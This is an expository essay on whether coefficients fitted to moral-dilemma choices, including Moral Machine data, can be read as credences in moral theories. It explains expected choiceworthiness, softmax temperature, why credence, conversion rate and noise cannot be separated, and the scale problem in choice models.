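# What fitted weights on moral theories measure: credence, response noise and the scaling of value between theories

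## Moral theories, credences and choice models

A sacrificial dilemma is a choice between letting several people die and killing one person to save them. In the best-known example, the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a group of people towards a single bystander. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists put such dilemmas to large numbers of people, fit a statistical model of choice to the answers, and report a weight for each moral consideration or theory in the model. Such a weight could be read as a degree of belief, so that a large weight on saving lives would mean a person is fairly confident in utilitarianism. Whether that reading is right depends on what philosophers mean by a degree of belief in a moral theory and on what a choice model does with people's answers.

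In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten others, or refrain. She is 60% confident in hedonistic utilitarianism, on which killing is permissible and refraining is wrong, and 40% confident in a non-consequentialist theory with the opposite verdicts. To put numbers on the case, suppose the utilitarian theory counts only net lives saved, so killing scores 9 and refraining scores 0. Suppose the other theory is deontological, meaning it is based on duties and prohibitions, and counts only violations of the rule against killing, so killing scores −1 and refraining scores 0.

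Sophie's 60% and 40% are credences. A credence is a degree of belief that a moral theory is true, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and a person's credences sum to 1 over the theories she considers. MacAskill and colleagues use "theory" loosely enough to cover a single consideration, such as whether killing is morally equivalent to letting die. They also leave open whether the credences that matter are the ones a person has or the ones she ought to have given her evidence. Survey answers could at best be evidence about the ones she has. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a 2020 paper on artificial agents that must compromise between theories, takes credences as fixed in advance. A researcher who fits a choice model instead estimates weights from choices.

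### The arbitrary zero and unit

The 9 and the −1 are choiceworthiness numbers. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, or, in the wording of MacAskill and colleagues, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Some theories only rank options, while others also specify the size of the gaps between them. The usual way to work out those sizes is to look at how the theory ranks gambles. If a theory ranks saving one person for certain exactly as high as an even chance of saving two or no one, then on that theory the gap between saving no one and saving one is as large as the gap between saving one and saving two.

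Gambles settle how the gaps compare with each other and nothing more. Thermometers give a familiar parallel. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different size, and a reading converts by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. "Twenty degrees is twice as warm as ten" holds in Celsius and fails in Fahrenheit, where the same two readings are 68 and 50. "The rise from 10 to 30 is twice the rise from 10 to 20" holds on both scales, since the rises are 36 and 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Choiceworthiness of this kind behaves in the same way. Anyone may multiply all of a theory's numbers by the same positive constant k and add any constant c,

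new CW(A) = k × CW(A) + c,

and the new numbers represent the same theory. The utilitarian theory's 9 and 0 could as well be 18 and 0, or 109 and 100. The deontological theory's −1 and 0 could be −50 and 0.

This freedom matters only when someone compares two theories, because the −1 and the −50 look very different next to a 9. MacAskill and colleagues call two theories unit-comparable if it makes sense to say that a difference between two options on one theory is some number of times as great as a difference between two options on the other. For Sophie, one such claim would be that one killing, if the deontological theory is true, is as serious as the loss of ten lives, if the utilitarian theory is true.

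Celsius and Fahrenheit are scales for the same quantity, so anyone can find the factor of 1.8 between them by comparing readings from two thermometers in the same water. There is no similar measurement for converting between a theory that counts lives and a theory that counts violations. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens combining them to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Some pairs of theories do seem to have a common point. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of two utilitarian theories that agree entirely about humans and differ only over whether animals count, where it is natural to give a human life the same value on both. Philosophers dispute whether lives and violations have any such common point, and several have proposed conventions for rescaling theories that lack one.

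### Expected choiceworthiness

Suppose that the comparison does make sense. Write C₁ for the credence in theory 1, CW₁(A) for its choiceworthiness for option A, and k₁ for its conversion rate, which is how much one unit of the theory's choiceworthiness counts for in a unit common to all the theories. The expected choiceworthiness of A is then

EC(A) = C₁ × k₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × k₂ × CW₂(A) + …

with one term for each theory. MacAskill and colleagues hold that where theories are comparable and credences well defined, a person should choose the option for which this sum is highest. Their main argument is an analogy with uncertainty about facts: a doctor unsure which disease a patient has weighs how good or bad each treatment would be by how likely each disease is, and they see no reason to treat uncertainty about morality differently.

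One might think it simpler for Sophie to act on the theory she believes most. That rule has an odd consequence, which MacAskill and colleagues bring out by letting her notice that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different versions, each with a credence of 30%. The non-consequentialist theory, at 40%, is now her favourite, and the rule tells her to refrain although nothing of substance has changed. Expected choiceworthiness is immune to this, because 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 is the same as 0.6 × 9. It can also recommend a hedge that neither theory ranks first. Zanetti, a philosopher of science, gives a case with three options worth 100, 80 and 0 on one theory and 0, 80 and 100 on another. With credence split evenly the middle option has an expected value of 80 and the other two have 50. (The example takes it for granted that the two theories' numbers are already on a common scale.)

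In Sophie's case, the conversion rate can change what she should do even when her credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The common unit here is one net life saved. If one violation converts to 10 lives, killing has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 1.4 and refraining has 0, so she should kill. If one violation converts to 20 lives, killing has an expected choiceworthiness of 5.4 − 8 = −2.6, so she should refrain. Someone who saw only her choice could not tell whether it came from her credences or from the rate.

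### From values to choices

Expected choiceworthiness is a rule for what a person ought to do, but people's actual choices are less regular. The same person may answer the same dilemma differently on two days. Choice models account for this by predicting a probability for each answer. They most often calculate these probabilities from the options' values using the softmax rule, also called the logit rule, under which a person chooses the better option more often as its lead in value grows.

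Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, derive the rule from a random-utility model, which is a model in which a chooser always takes the option that looks best but sees each option's value with an error. Let options A and B have values V(A) and V(B). At each choice a fresh random error is added to each value, and the chooser takes whichever total is larger. She therefore picks A whenever the error on B exceeds the error on A by less than A's lead, V(A) − V(B). The probability of that depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the answer takes a simple form:

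P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)) / τ))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and τ is the temperature, which sets how noisy choices are. The temperature is the scale of the errors, so it has the same units as the values it divides. When τ is close to 0, the chooser nearly always takes the better option, and when it is very large, she chooses each option about half the time. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two values, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The Gumbel assumption is rather specific, and normally distributed errors would not give this formula. Franke and Degen offer another justification, that softmax is the least committal distribution for a given average value, which lets a modeller use the rule without assuming Gumbel errors.

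Suppose a researcher fits such a model to one person's answers, with the temperature set to 1, as is usual. She reports a coefficient of 0.4 for each net life saved and 2.0 for each rule violation, with violations counting against an option. In a dilemma where killing one person saves several, the lead of killing over refraining is 0.4 times the net lives saved, minus 2.0. The formula then gives the following.

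| Killing one person saves | Net lives saved | Lead of killing | Probability of choosing to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9 | 3.6 − 2.0 = 1.6 | 0.83 |

The probability of one half in the middle row could describe a person who is indifferent between the options or one who is torn between them. Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish the two in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Their example of indifference is a trolley about to hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and their example of conflict is a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers. They show that standard models of this family treat any indecision as noise between two decisive answers, so they represent indifference and conflict in the same way.

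Researchers estimate the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the full set of observed answers as probable as possible under the model. If a person faces each of the three dilemmas in the table 100 times and chooses to kill 40, 50 and 83 times respectively, the best-fitting coefficients are 0.4 and 2.0, to one decimal place. Halving both would keep the point of indifference at five net lives, but the model would then predict 45, 50 and 69 choices to kill, and the observed answers would be about 280 times less probable. The fitted coefficients therefore depend on how steeply the answers change with the number of net lives, as well as on the point of indifference.

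Doubling both coefficients, to 0.8 and 4.0, and setting the temperature τ to 2 leaves every choice probability unchanged, because dividing by τ cancels the doubling. The two descriptions therefore cannot be told apart, however many answers are collected. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data could fix it uniquely. In this model the ratio of value to temperature is identified, but value and temperature separately are not. Franke and Degen call a model that leaves both free "overspecified", and researchers avoid the problem by fixing the temperature at 1. Flanigan and Si find a different failure of identification, which concerns priorities about a decision rule's overall effects, such as not burdening one group disproportionately across all the cases it handles. They prove that some priorities of this general kind cannot be detected from answers to one case at a time.

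None of this matters to a researcher who only wants to predict answers. Franke and Degen distinguish models built only for prediction, whose internal numbers need not mean anything, from models whose internal numbers represent something in the world, such as a person's values. A model whose coefficients are read as degrees of belief is of the second kind.

### Two ways of putting theories into a fit

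The calculation above put lives and violations into a single sum, and one softmax turned the sum into a probability. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, did the same with about 15.2 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on whom a driverless car should spare. Their "Utilitarian" model gives each of twenty kinds of character, from girls to female doctors to dogs, its own utility and adds up the utilities on each side of the road. Their "Deontological" model has one penalty for a side that the car can save only by swerving and another for pedestrians who are crossing illegally. A "Hybrid" model adds the two together, with twenty-two fitted numbers and no separate temperature. These numbers describe the respondents as a group, while *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applies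 the same kind of weighted sum to individual respondents and calls each person's weights on features such as young or old "moral principles".

The alternative is a mixture. Each theory gets a softmax of its own, with its own temperature, and the model averages the resulting probabilities:

P(A) = π × P₁(A) + (1 − π) × P₂(A)

P₁(A) is the probability that someone who follows theory 1 alone chooses A, and π is the mixing proportion, the estimated share of answers that follow theory 1. A mixture model does not add lives and violations together in one sum. Raising the number of people saved from ten to ten thousand therefore has no effect on answers that follow the deontological theory, whereas in the summed model enough lives will outweigh any violation.

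Models often assign one theory to each person rather than to each answer. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) uses a latent class choice model, in which a few classes with distinct moral preferences represent the moral variety of a society. The classes need not correspond to textbook theories. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), an economic experiment on social preferences and Kantian moral concerns, has two types of participant who differ in their estimated degree of morality and in how much they dislike being ahead of others. In its neutral condition, with 108 participants, the estimated shares of the two types are 0.553 and 0.447. Each has a standard error of 0.134, so it is unclear which type is larger.

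Those shares lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, as credences must. The coefficients from the summed model, 0.4 and 2.0, do not meet these conditions, but dividing each by their total of 2.4 gives 0.17 and 0.83, which do. Sophie's 0.6 and 0.4 also meet them, and are stipulated to be degrees of belief. This leaves open whether either fitted pair also represents degrees of belief.

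## Weighted-sum models: one coefficient, three quantities

Reading a fitted weight as a degree of belief works best when the respondent has credences and acts on them. Suppose she divides her credence between a utilitarian and a deontological theory whose values are comparable, and she favours the option with the higher expected choiceworthiness, apart from softmax noise in her answers. A researcher who knows nothing about her credences fits a weighted-sum model to those answers. Even then, the coefficients will not be her credences, and a few lines of algebra show what they will be.

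### Deriving the coefficient

Put expected choiceworthiness in the place of value in the softmax rule. The respondent then chooses option A over option B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(EC(A) − EC(B)) / τ))

Expected choiceworthiness is a sum with one term for each theory, so A's lead over B is such a sum too. Let D₁ stand for CW₁(A) − CW₁(B), which is A's lead on theory 1 in that theory's own units. Dividing the whole lead by the temperature gives

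(EC(A) − EC(B)) / τ = (C₁ × k₁ / τ) × D₁ + (C₂ × k₂ / τ) × D₂ + …

The researcher's model multiplies each theory's lead by one unknown number and adds up the results, β₁ × D₁ + β₂ × D₂ + …, before applying the same formula. (The Greek letter β, beta, is the usual symbol for a fitted coefficient.) If the two sums are to agree on every dilemma, they have to agree term by term, so

β₁ = C₁ × k₁ / τ

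and likewise for the other theories. A theory's fitted coefficient equals the credence in it, multiplied by its conversion rate and divided by the temperature.

The coefficient can't be read as a credence, because it has units and a credence does not. In the running example it is 0.4 per net life, and it would be 4.0 if the researcher counted lives in tens. The arbitrary zero of each theory doesn't affect the coefficient, because it cancels in D₁.

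The term-by-term step works only if the dilemmas vary the theories' leads independently of each other. If every dilemma offers exactly one killing, the deontological lead is always −1, and the 2.0 will also include any habit of leaving things as they are. Adding dilemmas in which helping the larger group breaks no rule would let the researcher separate that habit from the effect of the deontological lead.

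### Counting the unknowns

For K theories the model has K coefficients, and enough answers of the right kind would determine all of them. But the coefficients depend on 2K − 1 unknowns about the respondent. K − 1 of these are credences, since credences sum to 1 and the last one follows from the others. Another K − 1 are conversion rates, since the common unit can be the unit of one of the theories, whose rate is then 1 by definition. The remaining unknown is the temperature. The K coefficients therefore leave K − 1 degrees of freedom undetermined.

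With two theories there are three unknowns and two coefficients, so one unknown is free. With five theories there are nine unknowns and five coefficients, so four are free. The number of unknowns equals the number of coefficients only for someone certain of a single theory, who has no division of credence to estimate. Collecting more answers narrows the margin of error around each coefficient, but K − 1 unknowns would stay free even if the researcher knew every coefficient exactly.

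Bayesian methods do not remove the problem either. A researcher could put separate priors, meaning probability distributions chosen before seeing the answers, on credence, conversion rate and temperature, and then update them on the answers to estimate each quantity. But the answers bear on the three quantities only through the coefficients, so among combinations that give the same coefficients, the researcher will still favour whichever ones the prior favoured.

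### Three respondents behind the same coefficients

The respondent in the running example has coefficients of 0.4 per net life and 2.0 per violation, and she is indifferent when killing one person saves five net lives. Take one net life as the common unit, so that the utilitarian theory's conversion rate is 1. Write C for her credence in the utilitarian theory and k for the number of lives to which one violation converts. The coefficients give two equations:

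0.4 = C / τ

2.0 = (1 − C) × k / τ

Any credence C between 0 and 1 satisfies both if τ = 2.5 × C and k = 5 × C / (1 − C). The table shows three such solutions for the dilemma in which killing one person saves ten, a net gain of nine lives. Refraining has an expected choiceworthiness of 0 in all three.

| Credence in the utilitarian theory | Lives per violation | Temperature, in lives | Expected choiceworthiness of killing | Divided by temperature | Probability of choosing to kill |
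|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 2.25 | 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 45 = 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.83 |

The respondent with a credence of 0.9 is nearly sure that only lives matter, but she thinks that if she is wrong, one killing is as serious as the loss of 45 lives. Her answers are rather noisy. The respondent with a credence of 0.1 is nearly sure that killing violates a duty, thinks that such a violation is about as serious as the loss of half a life, and answers with little noise. Because all three respondents have the same coefficients, they have the same probability of killing in every dilemma of this kind, not only the one in the table.

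The respondent with a credence of 0.1 may well be implausible, since few deontologists would rate a forbidden killing at half a life. But that judgement about conversion rates comes from outside the answers. A researcher willing to assume, for example, that a violation converts to at least five lives can conclude that the respondent's credence in utilitarianism is at least 0.5. With two theories, fixing any one of the three quantities determines the other two. With K > 2 theories, fixing one is not enough. For example, an exact measurement of the temperature, in the units of one theory, would give the credence in that theory but leave K − 2 numbers free.

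The answers alone limit the triples in one way. Since a credence cannot exceed 1 and τ = 2.5 × C, the temperature cannot exceed 2.5 lives. This limits the noise but still allows any credence between 0 and 1.

### What the answers settle

The sign of a coefficient can still be interpreted. Conversion rates and temperatures are positive and credences are never negative, so a theory's coefficient cannot be negative if the person maximises expected choiceworthiness. A clearly negative coefficient would mean that she tends to choose against the theory, which no credence in it could explain. A coefficient close to zero is harder to interpret, because it could come from a low credence or from a substantial credence in a theory that, in her view, has little at stake in these dilemmas.

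The exchange rate survives too. Dividing one coefficient by the other cancels the temperature:

β₂ / β₁ = (C₂ × k₂) / (C₁ × k₁)

In the example, the exchange rate is 2.0 / 0.4, or five net lives per violation, for all three respondents in the table. It is easy to confuse with the conversion rate, which is also measured in lives per violation. The conversion rate is how serious a violation would be if the deontological theory were true, whereas the exchange rate is how many lives it takes to offset a violation for someone who is unsure whether that theory is true. The two rates are equal only for someone with equal credence in both theories, as in the first row of the table. Sophie, whose credences were 0.6 and 0.4, would be indifferent at 6.7 net lives if a violation converted to 10 lives, and at 13.3 if it converted to 20. The exchange rate is enough for many practical questions. A hospital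 ethics board, for example, can use it to find how much benefit people require before they accept a harmful act, without asking what anyone believes.

Finally, the predicted choices survive. This cuts both ways, because it means that no further dilemma about lives and violations could tell the three respondents apart. Offering three options at once would not help, since the softmax probabilities for three options also depend only on expected choiceworthiness divided by temperature. Neither would offering gambles over lives, which would change only the leads D₁ and D₂. (Decision theorists meet a similar obstacle when they try to separate a person's beliefs about facts from her values by observing her choices among bets.)

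Flanigan and Si show that standard models cannot tell conflict from indifference. They propose a more general model that keeps the evidence from each priority separate and lets people report either state. In their simulations, such reports considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences. However, the reports would not distinguish the three respondents in the example if people report conflict when opposing considerations are large relative to the noise in their judgement. The separate pieces of evidence are the same for all three respondents, so they would report conflict in the same dilemmas. At five net lives, for instance, each has a utilitarian term of 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 and a deontological term of −2.0.

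### Making the weights sum to 1

A coefficient divided by the total of all the coefficients is a weight share. For two theories the share of theory 1 is

β₁ / (β₁ + β₂) = C₁ × k₁ / (C₁ × k₁ + C₂ × k₂)

Taking shares cancels the temperature, because it appears in every coefficient. This helps when comparing people, since some answer more noisily than others. The conversion rates do not cancel, so all three respondents in the table have the same shares, 0.17 and 0.83, even though their credences in utilitarianism are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1.

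The shares equal the credences only if the conversion rates are equal. In this example, that would mean one killing, if the deontological theory is true, is exactly as serious as the loss of one life, if the utilitarian theory is true. A respondent who thought so would have a credence of 0.17 in utilitarianism and a temperature of 0.42 lives. A researcher who reports the shares as credences has therefore assumed a conversion rate of 1, perhaps unknowingly.

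### Choice models of the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine supplied the data for several weighted-sum fits. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, by Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, describes each outcome by 24 counts, such as the number of old men or the number of pedestrians crossing on a red light. It converts these counts into 18 abstract features, so that an old man counts under both "old" and "male". Each respondent has her own weights on these features. The softmax has no temperature term, which is equivalent to fixing the temperature at 1.

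A respondent typically answers 13 either-or dilemmas, which is too few to determine 18 weights. Kim and colleagues handle this by assuming that each person's weights are normally distributed around the average weights of her group, such as her country. The group averages have a prior centred on zero. Another prior covers the correlations between weights, so that a model can learn that people who value infants tend to value pregnant women as well. They illustrate the method with 1,287 answers from 99 respondents in Denmark.

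In a test on data from 10,000 respondents, the model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its accuracy rose as the sample grew from 4 respondents to 128. A version that treated each respondent separately did not improve, which suggests that much of the information about an individual's weights came from the rest of the group. The priors help estimate the coefficients, but they don't help divide a coefficient into credence, conversion rate and temperature, because the model has no separate terms for these.

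Kim and colleagues also found that 1,727 respondents from the United States answered more slowly in dilemmas where the model gave a probability close to one half. They take this as evidence that the model represents how people resolve moral dilemmas. The finding does support the idea that people weigh considerations against each other, and that the model gets the balance roughly right. But the predicted probability depends only on the coefficients, so the pattern would look the same whatever credences lay behind them. Kim and colleagues make no claim about credences and describe the weights as how a respondent values each feature.

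Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, fitted a single set of weights to about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions. Their main choice model was an early version of the Hybrid model, which adds character utilities and moral principles. They call the coefficient of a principle, such as the penalty for swerving, its "importance". They justify the softmax rule by supposing that individuals vary randomly around shared utilities, so disagreement between people is part of the noise. In the later analysis of 15.2 million decisions, Agrawal and colleagues called the coefficient a principle's "strength" and compared their models on held-out answers. The Deontological model, with its two penalties, predicted 63.0% correctly, the Utilitarian model 71.9%, and the Hybrid model 75.6%. A table lookup that gave the most common answer to each dilemma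 reached 80.4%, but it was tested on the same data used to build the table.

The Hybrid model resembles the two-theory example, except that the fit also estimates the twenty character utilities, such as how much the utilitarian theory values a girl or a dog. The 22 coefficients give 19 ratios between characters, one ratio between the two penalties, and one overall size for each theory. The two sizes depend on three quantities (a credence, a conversion rate and a temperature), so one number stays free, as in the example.

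Agrawal and colleagues then kept adding features until the choice model predicted as well as a neural network, at 76.8%. They call this final model "entirely interpretable". For comparison, they ran a more automatic procedure, a Bayesian regression that began with all two-way and three-way combinations of the original features and dropped those with no clear effect. It reached 75.8%. The two fits give quite different coefficients for the same features.

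| | Final choice model | Bayesian regression |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.339 | 0.692 |
| Dog | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Crossing signal | 1.115 | 0.950 |
| Car side (a penalty for swerving) | −0.427 | −0.274 |
| Dog relative to man | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Crossing signal relative to man | 3.3 | 1.4 |

In the final choice model, a dog's coefficient is almost as large as a man's even though respondents preferred humans, because most of that preference is captured by a separate feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals, which has a weight of 1.034. The crossing signal's coefficient can't be interpreted alone either, since the model also contains many terms for combinations such as "legally crossing humans". The ratio of two coefficients gives an exchange rate only when no other feature changes with them. Otherwise, the exchange rate has to be calculated from the full set of predicted choices.

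The final model also gives criminals a coefficient of −0.093, so adding a criminal to a group makes people slightly less willing to save it, other things being equal. Dividing this coefficient by the total would give a negative share, which cannot be a credence. A theory can assign negative value to saving someone, though this may be repugnant, so coefficients of this kind have to be part of what a theory values rather than the degree of belief in it.

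### Fits from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has kept the weighted sum and mostly uses the weights as an input to something else. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a society could decide which options are acceptable. Following Kim and colleagues, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which for two options is the same as the softmax rule, to Moral Machine answers by maximum likelihood. This gave 24 weights for each of 137 countries, and each country is then treated as a voter with those weights as its utilities. Their voting rules use only how each voter ranks the options and which ones it approves of. Doubling all of a country's weights would not change its ranking, and neither would dividing the weights differently into credences and conversion rates, so this use of the weights does not require separating the three quantities.

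*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), on fair rules for making many decisions in sequence, also fits one logistic regression per country, for countries with at least 1,000 responses. It first rescales the feature differences to mean zero and variance one, which already fixes a unit for every feature. It also penalises large coefficients, which shrinks them towards zero as a higher temperature would, although the effect is probably small with thousands of answers per country. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) handles the problem of too few answers per person differently, by keeping only Moral Machine respondents who gave between 100 and 500 responses. It also screens out bots.

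In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network on Moral Machine answers, which reached 77% accuracy, and extracted a weight for each character by comparing characters in pairs. They report the weights relative to a man, whose weight is 1.0. Dividing by one coefficient removes the temperature, as taking weight shares does, and leaves exchange rates between characters. They also say that contradictory answers in the training data push the network towards intermediate probabilities, so that it learns which features of a dilemma produce "genuine moral uncertainty". But a probability near one half could come either from uncertain respondents or from respondents who are certain but evenly split.

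*BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that design experiments, contains a simulated Moral Machine participant. A logistic regression makes the participant's choices, and a language model puts them into words. The language model's prompt presents the regression weights as the importance the participant places on each attribute, on a scale from −1 to 1. A logistic regression has no degrees of belief about ethics, but a researcher who fitted a weighted-sum model to its choices would still get coefficients and could turn any positive ones into shares that sum to 1.

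None of these studies presents its fitted weights as credences in moral theories. Work that needs credences and looks for a source of them makes that connection more readily. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* suggests that a designer could set an artificial agent's credences from the designer's own beliefs or by surveying the people affected. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) treats credences as a proxy for the proportion of people who favour each theory, and says researchers typically elicit them with generic scenarios such as trolley problems or the Moral Machine. It sets aside how to assign choiceworthiness values, but notes that a deontological ban on torture might carry ten times the value consequentialism assigns.

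If the survey yields coefficients from a weighted sum, a factor of that size greatly changes the credence they imply. If a researcher assumes that one violation converts to five lives, the example respondent's answers imply a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism. If the researcher assumes 50 lives instead, the same answers imply 0.91.

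## Response noise and what the temperature absorbs

With two theories, a researcher who knew the temperature, measured in lives, could work out the credences and the conversion rate from the coefficients, but she cannot work out the temperature from the answers alone. Economists who study travel and consumer choices call this the problem of scale.

### Error variance and the coefficients

The Gumbel errors behind the softmax rule have a standard deviation of about 1.28 times the temperature, so a respondent with a temperature of 1.25 lives makes errors with a standard deviation of 1.6 lives. Multiplying all her values and errors by the same positive number would leave every answer unchanged, so we can estimate only the size of her errors relative to her values.

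In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose write each estimated coefficient as a taste (how much the chooser values something, such as a shorter journey) multiplied by the scale (the inverse of the temperature). Researchers often say they set the scale to 1, but Hess and Rose point out that this only means they estimate the product.

Setting the temperature to 1 means measuring values in units of noise. A coefficient of 0.4 per net life means that each additional net life saved raises the value of killing, relative to not killing, by 0.4 times the temperature. Another person's temperature may correspond to a different number of lives, so her coefficients may be in a different unit.

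A second respondent has coefficients of 0.2 per net life and 1.0 per violation, half those of the first respondent (0.4 and 2.0). Both have an exchange rate of five net lives per violation, but the second respondent's answers change half as steeply with the number of lives. When killing one person saves ten, she chooses to kill 69% of the time, against 83% for the first respondent. This difference could reflect more noise or different moral views. If the first respondent has a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism, a conversion rate of five lives per violation and a temperature of 1.25 lives, the second could have the same credence and conversion rate and a temperature of 2.5 lives. She could also have the same temperature as the first, with a credence of 0.25 and a conversion rate of 1.67 lives per violation, in which case the two would be equally noisy but disagree about ethics. We can therefore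 conclude that she is twice as noisy only if we assume that the two share the same credence and conversion rate.

Vincent and Stewart (2020), in *The case of muddled units in temporal discounting*, show how easily researchers overlook the units of a parameter. In one of their examples, Kim and Zauberman tested whether looking at pictures of lingerie models changes men's sense of time. They fitted a power law, in which perceived duration equals a constant times the stated duration raised to an exponent. The constant was 0.998 for the men who saw the pictures and 0.610 for the control group, and they concluded that time felt longer to the first group. But the exponents were 0.68 and 0.73, and the unit of the constant depends on the exponent, so the two constants have different units and can't be compared directly.

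The same problem arises in a moral choice model that lets people respond less than proportionally to larger numbers. Suppose the utilitarian term is b × nᵃ, where n is the number of net lives. One person has b = 0.4 and a = 1, and another has b = 0.9 and a = 0.6, so the second seems to give lives more weight. If the researcher counts lives in tens, however, the same answers give b values of 4.0 and 3.6, and the first person seems to give lives more weight. Vincent and Stewart fix this by moving the constant inside the power, writing (g × n)ᵃ. Then g is measured per life for everyone, here 0.4 and 0.84, and counting in tens multiplies both values by ten, so their order stays the same.

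### Averages over people who differ in noise

To get a result for a group, researchers often average its members' coefficients. Suppose the group consists of the first respondent and a much more consistent person, whose coefficients are 4.0 per net life and 4.0 per violation. The consistent person is indifferent at one net life and chooses to kill 98% of the time at two.

| | Per net life | Per violation | Net lives per violation | Utilitarian share |
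|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5 | 17% |
| Consistent respondent | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 50% |
| Average of the coefficients | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 42% |

Averaging the two people's shares gives 33%, while the share calculated from the average coefficients is 42%. The second figure is higher because each person's influence on it is proportional to the sum of her coefficients. These sums are 2.4 and 8.0, so the consistent respondent has 77% of the influence. If her answers became ten times noisier but neither person's values changed, both her coefficients would fall to 0.4, and the share from the average coefficients would drop to 25%. There may be good reasons to give consistent people more influence, but averaging coefficients does this whether or not the researcher has considered them.

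Fitting one set of coefficients to everyone's pooled answers has a different effect. Imagine a population whose members never answer inconsistently. Each has a threshold number of net lives, above which she always kills and below which she always refrains. Suppose the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, centred on 5 with a scale of 2.5 lives. The share of people who kill when n net lives are at stake is then

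1 / (1 + exp(−(n − 5) / 2.5))

which is the softmax formula with coefficients of exactly 0.4 and 2.0. The temperature in such a fit measures how much people disagree, and it would be the same if each of them made no errors at all.

### The dispute over separating noise from taste

Economists can instead let coefficients vary from person to person. In a mixed logit model, each person's coefficients are drawn from a distribution whose shape the researcher estimates. Some of the variation may come from people caring about different things, and some from differences in how noisy their choices are, which economists call scale heterogeneity. Louviere and others have argued that researchers mistake much of the scale heterogeneity for differences in what people care about. Several models are designed to separate the two. The best known is the generalised multinomial logit, which multiplies each person's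 coefficients by a random scale specific to that person.

Hess and Rose consider these attempts misguided. They argue that the answers determine only the product of scale and taste, so a mixed logit whose coefficients may correlate with each other already allows for differences in scale. Adding a separate random scale can improve the fit only by giving the distribution of the product a more flexible shape. They illustrate this with 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between pairs of routes differing in travel time and cost. The table gives the log-likelihood of several models, where values closer to zero mean a better fit.

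| Coefficients for time and cost | Without a random scale | With a random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,378.70 | −10,257.30 |
| Normally distributed, may correlate | −9,653.97 | −9,347.30 |
| Lognormally distributed, may correlate | −9,326.70 | −9,323.86 |

A random scale adds one parameter to each model. In the first two rows it greatly improves the fit, which would have been taken in earlier work as proof that people differ in noise. In the last row it barely improves the fit, and the estimated spread of the scale is indistinguishable from zero. This is because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the scale adds no new shape. The choice of distribution alone determined whether people in Denmark appeared to differ in noise. It also affected estimates that matter in practice. In the first row, adding the scale cut the estimated value of an hour's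 travel time from 37.91 to 8.65 kroner.

Hess and Train (2017) make this point about correlations between coefficients in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*. People who respond strongly to a rebate on an efficient appliance also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, so the two coefficients correlate positively. People who dislike borrowing want rebates and avoid financing, which lowers the correlation. Differences in noise raise it, because people who choose more noisily have smaller coefficients on everything. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, we cannot determine from the choices how much each source contributes to it. The same problem arises with moral dilemmas. If people with large coefficients for lives also have large coefficients for violations, this may be because some of them choose more consistently, or because they take all moral considerations seriously.

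Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, hold that a model which sorts respondents into taste classes and noise classes separates differences in taste from differences in noise. Hess and Train name this model and reject that claim. Davis, Burton and Kragt worry more than Hess and Train do about how researchers interpret such models, and their examples show how allowing for differences in noise can hide differences in values. The usual test, which dates from Swait and Louviere (1993), first checks whether two groups have the same coefficients, and then whether the coefficients match after one group's are multiplied by a constant. If they match only after the multiplication, researchers conclude that the groups share their values and differ in noise.

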